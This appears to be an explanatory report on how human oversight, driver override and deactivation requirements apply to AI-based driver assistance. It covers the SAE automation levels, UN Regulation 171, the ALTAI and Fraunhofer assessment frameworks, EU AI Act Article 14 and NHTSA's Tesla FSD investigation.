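# Human oversight and driver override requirements for AI-based driver assistance systems

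## AI in driver assistance and the driver's role

A driver assistance system warns the driver or helps with steering, braking or accelerating, while the driver stays responsible for driving. Examples include lane centring, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a distance from the car ahead. Many such systems now depend on artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly neural networks that learn from recorded data to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians.

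A person who is responsible for a machine's driving needs some control over it. AI policy usually calls this human oversight, meaning a person's ability to understand what an AI system is doing, to intervene and to stop it. In a car, the overseer is an ordinary driver, often with no training on the particular system and only seconds to act. A trustworthiness assessment is a structured check of whether an AI system meets stated criteria such as safety, transparency and human oversight. For driver assistance, the assessment has to cover the manual, the dashboard and the pedals as well as the software.

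### The SAE levels and who is driving

Engineers and regulators classify vehicle automation using a six-level scale first issued in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the scale on who performs the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it. The table pairs SAE's names for the levels with the duties in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from PAVE, an American public education campaign.

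| Level | SAE name | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed together | Drives and supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Drives when the feature requests it |
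| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Never has to take over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Never has to take over |

The driver remains responsible at Level 2, even though the car can look as if it is driving itself. The United Nations calls such a system a driver control assistance system (DCAS). The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for DCAS, explains that the system performs only part of the control task, so the driver has to perform the rest and supervise the system. The safety blog Safe Autonomy (2021) explains that the Level 2 driver is responsible for detecting objects and events and responding to them, because the automation might or might not see a given object. *Levels of Automation*, from the US industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation,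 describes the driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning".

A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task while it is on, within limited conditions such as a traffic jam, and requests that the human take over when necessary. UNECE lets only systems at Levels 3 to 5 release the driver from the task, because only they, by definition, can manage every situation reasonably expected in those conditions without further input. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's table of the SAE roles, calls the person in the seat a "fallback-ready user". UNECE regulates these systems separately, under UN Regulation 185. Unlike a Level 2 driver, who must notice trouble unaided, a Level 3 user may, broadly, wait for the system's request.

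A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. A DCAS drops to Level 1 while it supports only steering or only speed. The levels also describe expected roles, regardless of what people actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

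Drivers are likely enough to neglect supervision that it should be planned for. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report mainly about Level 4 and above, compares human and machine strengths. It describes people as variable, with fatigue playing a role in repetitive and routine tasks, and machines as highly consistent in tasks that need constant vigilance. Level 2 systems rely on the human driver for that vigilance. UNECE expects the problem to grow as the technology improves, because drivers who trust a better system supervise it less.

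A vehicle's automation level does not indicate how safe it is. According to Safe Autonomy, a vehicle that does only the bare minimum for Level 2 is unlikely to be safe. The levels also make poor labels for drivers. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found that the levels reach users through the media and play a part in their car purchases, but do not match what those users understand or need to know. The researchers added that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

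### Sustained assistance and protective functions

Lane centring and distance keeping, used together, assist the driver for as long as the driver leaves them on. Automatic emergency braking is a protective function, meaning an assistance function that acts briefly to prevent a crash. It may do nothing noticeable for months and then brake hard for a second or two. SAE International leaves such functions out of its taxonomy because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. PAVE's chart puts emergency braking at Level 0, which in practice also leaves the driver's role unchanged. The names can mislead because lane keeping assistance, in SAE's usage, intervenes for a moment when the car is about to leave its lane, whereas lane centring steers continuously.

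The time available is one reason why oversight has to differ. In the original 2024 text of Regulation 171, a collision is imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 100 km/h, that point is about 77 metres from the obstacle, or less than three seconds of travel. Nobody can usefully supervise an intervention in that time. The driver needs to know beforehand whether emergency braking is available, and to be able to override it if it brakes unnecessarily. An off switch has a drawback, because a driver who uses it after one false alarm also loses the protection.

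A driver using sustained assistance may have to supervise it for hours, during which attention can lapse. Mistakenly believing that the car is steering can cause a crash. Switching the function off returns the car to ordinary driving, provided the driver knows it is off.

### Where the AI sits

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, divide automated driving into layers. Localisation establishes where the car is. Perception identifies what is around it and predicts what other road users will do. Planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, accelerator and brake commands. Two more layers handle interaction with people and system management, which covers faults and data. They report that AI is predominant in localisation, perception, planning and human interaction, less so in control, and only incidental in system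 management. They write mostly about higher automation, but a Level 2 car has to do much of the same work.

In a simple design, the only learned part is an object detector, a neural network that takes each camera image and outputs a list of objects, each with a type, position and confidence score. Hand-written code then estimates whether the car's path will cross an object's path and decides whether to brake. When a test goes wrong, an engineer can read the list to see whether the network missed a pedestrian or the code misjudged the gap.

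Other designs replace more of the hand-written code, up to a single network that maps camera images to a path or directly to steering and speed commands, which engineers call end-to-end learning. Such a network may contain no list of objects to inspect, and the dashboard's picture of surrounding traffic may not show what determined the steering. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is towards this end of the range. Despite its name, it requires a supervising driver, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classes it as driver assistance. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes NHTSA as saying that FSD relies exclusively on cameras and software to detect the roadway and project a path along it.

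AI may also monitor the driver. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft reference document from an expert group, covers driver assessment and occupant monitoring as well as perception, planning and end-to-end driving. A vehicle may therefore use one learned component to assess whether the driver is fit to supervise another.

### Why learned components are harder to oversee

Learned components can fail without detecting the failure. A control unit can light a warning when a broken cable cuts off a signal, but a neural network that receives a washed-out image still returns an answer, which may be wrong without any sign of error. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, accounts for such failures. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", which are roughly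 outputs that are not good enough even though nothing has broken.

NHTSA is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's FSD, which has a function meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and then warn the driver. CleanTechnica (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the function "fails to detect and/or warn the driver appropriately" in such conditions. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, and the inquiry now covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* describes as a required step before a recall. The defect is suspected but not yet established, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a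 "potential failure".

The same weakness affects status lights, because under Regulation 171 a system counts as active when it is assisting and "considers itself to be within its system boundaries". If the system misjudges whether it is within those boundaries, the light will show the driver the wrong status.

The limits of a learned component are also hard to describe. A system boundary is a limit or condition, such as speed, weather or road type, within which the manufacturer designed the system to assist. A manual can state a minimum speed in one line, but a network's limits depend on its training data, and nobody set them deliberately. The International Transport Forum considers it next to impossible to assemble data on every situation a vehicle will meet, and adds that as the more sophisticated algorithms perform better, people are less able to explain their outputs. Fernández Llorca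 and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to the standardised dummies used on test tracks, and the system could still miss pedestrians with different clothing and appearance. It is hard to see how a manual would explain that to a driver. Even a simple warning about fog leaves the driver to judge how much fog is too much.

Software updates can also change a system's behavior in unintended ways. Retraining can alter numerical weights throughout a network, so improving performance in one situation may worsen it in another. A driver who has spent a year learning how the car behaves may find that it behaves differently after an update. Even a targeted fix can be inadequate. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update for the visibility problem might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

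Regulators face a difficulty because an approval covers the system as it was on the day of the test. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. It is harder to decide whether a change is significant when a network has been retrained than when a line of code has been edited. Regulation 171 provides an identification number for the software relevant to approval, which at least helps an assessor tie a result to a version.

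### Who assesses these systems

In type approval, an authority certifies before sale that a vehicle type meets the applicable regulations. The European Union uses type approval and takes many of its technical requirements from UN regulations. For a DCAS, the manufacturer submits design documentation and a representative vehicle. The assessment combines an audit of the documentation, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring by the manufacturer once the cars are in use. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that EU law also allows exemptions for new technology that departs from the existing requirements, provided that road safety does not suffer.

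In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against national standards and sell them without prior approval. The regulator can intervene mainly after vehicles go on sale, through recalls and investigations such as the one into FSD.

Consumer ratings assess cars beyond the legal minimum. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) obtains cars already on the market, tests them under standardised procedures and compares the results. It announces those procedures in advance, so manufacturers can design for the expected score.

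None of these schemes began as a check on AI. The UK Department for Transport's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) notes that several UN regulations, including those for emergency braking and DCAS, require a functional safety assessment, but that no UN framework exists for assessing AI within a safety-critical system. According to a proposal to UNECE's vehicle regulation forum the following year, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such features. The forum set up an expert group, which had a working draft by June 2026. In UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, the group asked for time until June 2027 to finish the draft, and GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks these meetings, records the extension. Work on measuring AI safety is at an earlier stage. *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, the entry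 for an international project on the subject from the German standards body DIN, gives June 2026 as the starting date.

In a voluntary AI audit, the manufacturer or a customer such as a fleet operator asks an assessor to check the system against a general framework for trustworthy AI or a specification such as ISO/PAS 8800. The assessor can ask about training data, known weaknesses and the driver's real ability to supervise, which a braking test on a track will not reveal. The audit does not replace type approval or self-certification.

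Under any of these schemes, an assessor judging whether a driver can carry the responsibility needs to establish what the manufacturer told the driver about the system and its limits, whether the driver always knows if the function is active, and whether the driver can override it or switch it off.

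## What general AI assessment frameworks ask about human oversight

General frameworks for trustworthy AI cover recruitment software and medical diagnosis as well as cars, so their oversight requirements do not refer to vehicle controls. An assessor who applies such a framework to driver assistance has to work out what each requirement means for a person at the wheel, and some requirements do not suit driving well.

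### The ALTAI checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on AI (2020), which the European Commission set up in 2018, published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a voluntary checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems. It covers seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets any of them.

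The group defines three forms of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, which can include leaving it off or overriding one of its decisions.

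A driver using lane centring does not fit neatly into any one of ALTAI's oversight categories. The system adjusts the steering continuously without the driver approving any of the adjustments, but the driver can take over at any moment. The driver monitors the operation, like a human on the loop, but has no say in the design. The driver also chooses whether to switch the function on, which is a power of a human in command. ALTAI allows more than one answer, but for a car it is more informative to record which powers the driver holds and which belong to the manufacturer's engineers.

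The other oversight questions concern training for the overseers, ways to detect and respond to harmful effects, a "stop button" or other procedure for safely aborting an operation, and extra controls for self-learning or autonomous systems. Under human agency, the organisation must also consider whether users could rely too much on the system and whether it could unintentionally interfere with their decisions. A manufacturer could truthfully answer yes to the stop button question without knowing whether drivers can find the button in time.

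### Applying the checklist to an emergency braking prototype

Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, applied ALTAI to SMIRK, an open-source research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object and the estimated time to collision falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes a camera image to a neural network and brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. If the image differs too much from the network's training data, a "safety cage" rejects it, and SMIRK disregards the network's answer and prompts the driver to take over. The researchers place SMIRK at Level 2, although SAE International excludes momentary interventions from its scale.

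The researchers invented a supplier, Company X, that was developing SMIRK for a carmaker. Two of them drafted answers to ALTAI's questions, two more refined the answers from an ethics perspective, and four from industry checked the result. No drivers took part, so the study can show whether the questions suit such a system, but not whether the oversight works.

Most of the questions suited the emergency brake. The researchers set aside those about users mistaking the system for a human or becoming attached to it, since the brake offers no social interaction. They also excluded questions on communication with users, accessibility, effects on society and the environment, and redress. They left out communication and accessibility because a supplier's component exchanges data with other parts of the car, while the carmaker designs the dashboard and explains the system to customers. That is reasonable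 for a supplier, but anyone assessing the finished car has to include those questions, because the driver's oversight depends heavily on what the carmaker explains.

The exclusion of redress is harder to accept. The researchers considered redress unnecessary because the driver remains ultimately responsible. Yet they also found that SMIRK decides to brake without the driver's input or approval, and that there is no procedure to abort the decision. They classed this as human-on-the-loop oversight and concluded that it was crucial to train Company X's developers in exercising it. The driver therefore remains responsible even though oversight passes to the developers, who can act only before or after a braking event.

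If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the driver cannot stop SMIRK from braking unnecessarily, and the car behind may then run into them. Borg and colleagues concluded from their hazard analysis that this false braking was the main hazard. The finding applies to one prototype, and its designers could have let the driver cancel the braking, for instance by pressing the accelerator.

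To prevent over-reliance, Borg and colleagues proposed a dashboard light that would show whether SMIRK was within its system boundaries and ready to intervene. They thought sounds might annoy drivers, and left the choice to the carmaker. They also wanted the car to tell the driver when it had braked for a pedestrian, to explain the sudden stop. The light would get its status from the safety cage, so it could not be more reliable than the cage.

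The takeover request also has a timing problem. In the outlined design, the network receives an image only once a collision is less than four seconds away, so a request leaves the driver less than four seconds to see the hazard and brake. "Handover" is also misleading, since the driver was driving all along and learns only that the system will not help.

Two of SMIRK's four planned versions would store camera and radar data and send it to Company X, whose engineers could study what went wrong. One of these would also retrain its network every night. It could identify missed pedestrians by comparing its output with the driver's braking, but drivers would have to report false alarms, perhaps through a feedback button, which would give them some influence over the design. Nightly retraining would create a daily risk of unintended changes, which is the kind of problem ALTAI's question about self-learning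 systems is meant to reveal.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

While ALTAI consists of questions, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the evidence that a developer should produce. It is an audit catalogue written mainly at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. An assessor first rates how strongly an application can restrict people's ability to perceive a situation and act. If the rating is low, as for a route planner, the assessor examines this area no further. An autonomous vehicle that carries people rates high. So do applications that by their nature give users little or no way to intervene, and these would include SMIRK.

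The researchers name AI-based steering as a case where users need suitable ways to intervene. They also give the example of a lane departure system that does not recognise orange road markings and so could prevent the driver from following a diversion at roadworks.

The catalogue defines some terms differently from ALTAI. In the catalogue, a human in the loop has to operate or confirm every task, while a human on the loop mainly supervises and can correct the application's decisions afterwards. Nobody can correct an emergency stop afterwards, so SMIRK would come close to the catalogue's category of "human-out-of-the-loop", in which people decide little more than whether to use the application. Assessors who write "human on the loop" in a report should say whose definition they are using.

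For human supervision, the developer has to document:

- how much control users have and how they exercise it
- how users can check that the application is working properly
- how they can recognise an error, and what they should then do
- what skills they need to supervise it and to judge when to intervene.

The developer also has to examine whether users could take over the application's tasks at short notice, including in the long term. For driver assistance, the concern is that drivers' skills fade with disuse.

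The developer must also document how to shut down the whole application and each subfunction. If the safety rating is high, the application needs a stop function that overrides everything else and stays in force until someone explicitly resets it. Poretschkin and colleagues based this on ISO 10218-1, a standard for industrial robots. A robot arm is usually safe once it has stopped, whereas switching off lane centring in a bend means the driver must steer immediately. The catalogue allows for this by requiring that users be taught how to intervene and what may happen when they do.

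In a car, this stop function corresponds to deactivating the assistance. Driver override would not be enough, because the assistance may resume when the driver releases the pedal. An assessor therefore has to examine override and deactivation separately.

The catalogue also requires a user manual that describes the application, how to use and supervise it correctly, and how to intervene. The developer has to track versions and review the manual at least once a year, which is too seldom for a car that receives several software updates in that time. Users also need to know about risks such as automation bias, the tendency to accept automated decisions without checking them. The developer has to decide how firmly to require that knowledge, with options ranging from a manual that users can look up, through terms they must read and confirm, to training and knowledge tests. A manual alone would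 be the weakest option because drivers can easily leave it unread.

This evidence is mostly documentation. The supervision item requires documentation and a process, while the item on human intervention requires only documentation. A real-world test must cover the safety functions, but it mainly establishes whether the application detects faults and responds to them. Strategies that pass control to the user also need tests, but the catalogue's items on them do not specify that ordinary users take part. A developer could arguably meet these requirements without observing any driver try to intervene.

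### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse surely includes a driver reading messages while the car steers. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

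| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Nearest counterpart for a driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | A manual that explains the system boundaries; status information while driving |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Warnings against over-trust |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knowing what the lights, warnings and movements of the car mean |
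| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Leaving the function off; driver override |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | Driver override; deactivation |

Point (a) covers most of what a driver needs to know but is the vaguest. Point (b) applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations. Driver assistance acts directly, so over-reliance means looking away from the road rather than accepting bad advice. The output in point (c) includes the car's movements, which a driver may have to interpret without explanation.

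Points (d) and (e) also need some adjustment. A driver can override braking but cannot reverse a collision the braking has caused. A literal halt may be dangerous on a motorway, where it is usually safer for the button to give the driver full control while the car keeps moving.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items, some very concrete and others abstract. They find it odd that point (b) singles out one psychological bias when exhaustion and motivation also matter. They also note that the paragraph covers a system's output but never its input. Understanding the input can be more useful to a driver. Someone who knows that the car relies on cameras can see low sun ahead and take over before the steering goes wrong.

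The article also assumes that an organisation is involved, with a provider supplying the system to a deployer and individuals given the task of overseeing it. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A fleet operator could arrange this for its drivers, but a private motorist has no employer to do so.

### Why Article 14 does not apply directly to cars

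Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act limits how the Act applies to products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I. These include the EU's type-approval regulation for motor vehicles, (EU) 2018/858, and its General Safety Regulation, (EU) 2019/2144. An AI system in a car can still count as high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's usual requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as human oversight, risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

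The Act affects vehicles through later legislation instead. The European Commission's *Article 107* page contains an amendment to the type-approval regulation. It requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) on AI systems that are safety components. The European Commission's *Article 109* page contains a parallel amendment to Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation. Article 11 concerns automated and fully automated vehicles, so this amendment is less relevant to systems that the driver supervises. Both amendments place the duty on the Commission rather than on manufacturers, and the Commission can take the requirements into account without necessarily adopting them.

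In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary for the mobility sector, describes it as refining existing legislation rather than introducing a new regime. That is accurate for cars, because the enacted text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps their exemption. Only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, along with some conditional rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments). The vehicle laws remain in Section B, which now also includes the machinery regulation. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028, but Article 14 will not start applying to cars on that date.

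The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products to check whether the AI meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could therefore test a car against the human oversight requirement even though that requirement does not apply to the car.

The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies. Lane centring would therefore probably qualify even if its manufacturer marketed it as a convenience feature, because a steering failure can kill people.

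The exemption may matter less in future. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states, without giving a date, that the laws in Section B will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. Until then, an assessor can use Article 14 as a benchmark, but the binding criteria have to come from vehicle law. A car that falls short of Article 14 does not breach the AI Act for that reason.

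### Conditions for effective oversight

A car could have every item in these frameworks and still leave its driver unable to prevent a crash. Sterz and colleagues approach the problem from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
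- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a fit state of mind.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

They also argue that the first three conditions are together necessary and sufficient for moral responsibility. They caution against equating this with legal responsibility, but the difference is a problem for driver assistance. Under the rules, the driver remains responsible for driving, while on this account a driver who could not have known about a hazard, or could not have acted, is not morally responsible for failing to avert it.

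The requirements for documentation, a clear status indication, and override and deactivation match the first two conditions only partly. Documentation and status indication correspond to the driver's epistemic access, and override and deactivation correspond to the driver's causal power.

Causal power is the better match, provided the control works in the time available. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to have an effect, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". They add that extreme time pressure can remove causal power, for example if an override is available for only a split second. A fast reaction can still count, since they consider a reflexive slam on a stop button a real decision. By this standard, SMIRK's driver has causal power over a missed pedestrian, because the brake pedal still works, but none over false braking. An assessor should therefore check causal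 power separately for each kind of failure.

Epistemic access is a weaker match because it is a state of the driver, whereas a manual and a light are features of the car. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the relevant objective. A driver who has never opened the manual may lack that knowledge, and so may one who read it a year ago and has two seconds to recall what the accelerator does during emergency braking.

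The requirements also depend on one another. A driver who does not know about an override can hardly use it. Using an override can also confuse the driver, if a nudge of the steering wheel suspends lane centring and the driver believes the car is still steering.

None of these requirements provides self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, and conclude that such oversight would be ineffective. They add that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to shift their attention to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness". A driver may understand automation bias and still stop paying attention after an hour on the motorway. This is the best argument for a separate requirement that the car check whether the driver can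 intervene.

Manufacturers have limited control over whether drivers have fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues discuss role conflicts, in which an overseer has another job that conflicts with oversight. Drivers arguably face a similar conflict, since many switch on assistance to do less, while oversight requires them to keep working. A product name or advertisement that promises rest makes the conflict worse, so an assessor has reason to look at marketing as well as the manual.

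The four conditions come from conceptual work rather than experiments. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how effective oversight must be in a given context. For driver assistance, much of the answer has to come from tests with ordinary drivers. If most of them cannot stay attentive while using a system, the assessor should count that against the system, even if the manual clearly tells them to watch the road.

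## Vehicle regulations and safety standards that supply the criteria

Most of the binding criteria for sustained driver assistance come from UN Regulation 171. Three ISO documents describe methods for finding and reducing the risks of such systems, and manufacturers generally adopt them voluntarily. China has issued its own mandatory standard, while the United States relies mainly on recalls after a car is on sale.

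### What UN Regulation 171 covers

Regulation 171 falls under the 1958 Agreement, a UN treaty whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Sixty-one parties applied the regulation at the time of a vote recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). Vehicle rules are an exclusive EU competence (European Commission, 2025), so the EU takes a single position on amendments for all its member states.

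The regulation covers cars, vans, buses and lorries with a DCAS. Paragraph 5 sets requirements for every system, including requirements on override, deactivation and driver information. Paragraph 6 adds rules for particular features, such as lane changes. The remaining technical paragraphs cover monitoring in use, validation, system information and software identification. Annex 3 explains how the authority audits the manufacturer's documents, and Annex 4 describes the physical tests.

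Some cars with lane centring and adaptive cruise control fall outside UN Regulation 171. UN Regulation 79, an older regulation on steering equipment, also covers automatic steering functions. Unless the manufacturer declares it part of a driver control assistance system (DCAS), a steering function approved under Regulation 79 does not need approval under Regulation 171, even if another system controls the speed at the same time. Two cars that feel similar to the driver may therefore have been approved under different criteria, so an assessor should start by asking for the approval certificate.

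Protective functions have their own regulations, such as UN Regulation 152 for emergency braking in cars. But Regulation 171 requires any vehicle with a DCAS to have emergency braking and either a lane departure warning or a function that prevents lane departure.

For the manufacturer's monitoring of cars in use, the original text defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the DCAS is in "on" mode and either injures someone enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar device. "On" mode includes stand-by, when the system is switched on but not controlling the car, so the definition covers a crash in which the driver wrongly believed that the car was steering. The manufacturer's records of such crashes are worth requesting in any assessment of mode awareness. A 2025 supplement added guidance on how approval authorities can share information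 about safety-critical occurrences through a common database.

### The driver is never replaced

UNECE writes in its introduction to the regulation that these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver", and concludes that responsibility for control does not transfer. Under the definitions, only the driver is in charge of the vehicle's dynamic control, and the system must assist without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any time. The general requirements oblige the manufacturer to give the driver a means of safely overriding or deactivating the system at any time.

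UNECE also relies on the driver to make up for known weaknesses in the system. It recognises that a system may not fully comply with traffic rules during manoeuvres that it proposes or starts, because the rules are complex and vary between countries. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". A manufacturer may also declare system boundaries that the system cannot detect, provided it convinces the authority that this does not affect safe operation. In many cases the manufacturer will presumably argue that the driver would notice the boundary. An assessor should look for evidence that drivers would do so, since making them responsible does not show that they can meet that responsibility.

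### "Shall", "shall aim to" and "shall be designed to"

UNECE words its requirements in three ways, which determine what counts as a failure.

- "The system shall" introduces a requirement that the system has to meet every time, including in all relevant tests. The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, so a single occasion on which the switch does not work is a failure.
- "The system shall aim to" introduces something the system should generally do, although circumstances may prevent it. Detecting system boundaries is in this group, as is avoiding a collision once the system has detected the risk.
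- "The system shall be designed to" introduces something that is hard to verify from performance alone, so the assessor examines the design. This wording applies to keeping the driver engaged and to keeping the system's actions controllable.

Once a system identifies that it has crossed a boundary, it must go into stand-by and notify the driver immediately, but it only has to aim to detect the boundary. A single failure to recognise that fog has made the cameras ineffective would therefore not necessarily breach the regulation. An assessor needs to know how often detection fails and in what conditions, as well as whether the notification works when detection succeeds.

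The regulation has two requirements about confusion. The controls and displays must be *designed* not to cause mode confusion with other systems in the vehicle, which an authority can check from drawings and explanations. The system's messages "shall not lead to confusion". Read literally, this second requirement concerns whether drivers are actually confused, which a design document cannot establish.

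### Three versions of the regulation

UNECE updates the regulation in numbered series of amendments, and the first two digits of an approval number identify the series. A new series does not by itself change the approval of a car already on the road, so several versions will remain relevant for years.

| Series | Status in December 2026 | Hands-off driving | System-initiated manoeuvres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
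| 00 (original text) | In force since 22 September 2024 | No provisions | Most rules left blank |
| 01 | In force since 26 September 2025 | On highways | On highways |
| 02 | Adopted in June 2026; probably in force from about January 2027 | On highways and "highway-like" roads | Also away from highways, and during hands-off driving |

A manoeuvre, such as a lane change, is system-initiated if the system starts it without the driver's command or confirmation. The original text mentions these manoeuvres but marks most of the specific rules for them, and for hands-off driving, as "Reserved". Above 10 km/h, the system has to ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is still looking at the road.

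The amendments that GlobalAutoRegs lists as the 01 series filled those gaps for highways. The regulation defines highways as roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or space separating the two directions of traffic. In hands-off driving, the system doesn't have to ask the driver to hold the wheel, but the driver still has to watch the road. The United Nations (2025) notified the parties of these amendments on 26 March 2025. None objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on every party that applies the regulation.

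The committee of parties to the 1958 Agreement has adopted the 02 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Like the 01 series, it becomes binding only after a period for objections. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) gives a provisional start date of 2 October for amendments adopted in March 2026, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 for the separate driverless-car rules from the June session. A similar date is likely for the 02 series. Until then, a car's approval under Regulation 171 should carry the digits 00 or 01.

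GlobalAutoRegs lists a late change to the 02 series that sets 1 September 2029 as a date for no longer accepting type approvals. UN regulations commonly phase out approvals under earlier series this way, so the date probably applies to new approvals under the 00 and 01 series. An assessor should confirm this in the published text.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the proposal's main additions are system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and while the system is withholding hands-on requests. A car could thus initiate a lane change while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The proposal also strengthens the monitoring of driver disengagement, a state in which the system infers that the driver is currently unable to supervise and intervene safely.

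### Highway-like roads

The 02 series also uses the term "highway-like road", which a draft supplement would add to the 01 series. In the draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, such a road has at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a physical separation between directions of traffic. It has no level crossings for pedestrians or trains and no ordinary intersections. Unlike a highway, it may be open to cyclists, so the manufacturer must show that the system operates safely around them.

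Under that draft, a car could withhold hands-on requests on these roads at up to 130 km/h. It would first have to verify the road's characteristics for at least 500 metres or 30 seconds, and it would have to ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before the road stops qualifying. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 250 metres in seven seconds. That is generous warning for a driver who is watching the road, but the car can give it only if it can identify in advance where the suitable stretch ends.

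The concept met resistance in May 2026 at the UN working party that drafts these rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's expert called it incompatible with China's road classification, France's said it was meant only for the 02 series, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party still sent the supplement for a vote in November 2026, and anyone assessing a car against the 01 series will need to check the result.

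One proposed clarification in the same supplement concerns the repeatability of algorithms that are not rule-based, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An engineer can expect hand-written braking code to respond the same way whenever it receives the same input. A neural network, which is not rule-based, may react differently in two test runs that look identical to an observer, because slight changes in light or position alter the camera image. One successful run is therefore weaker evidence for a learned component than for a simple rule.

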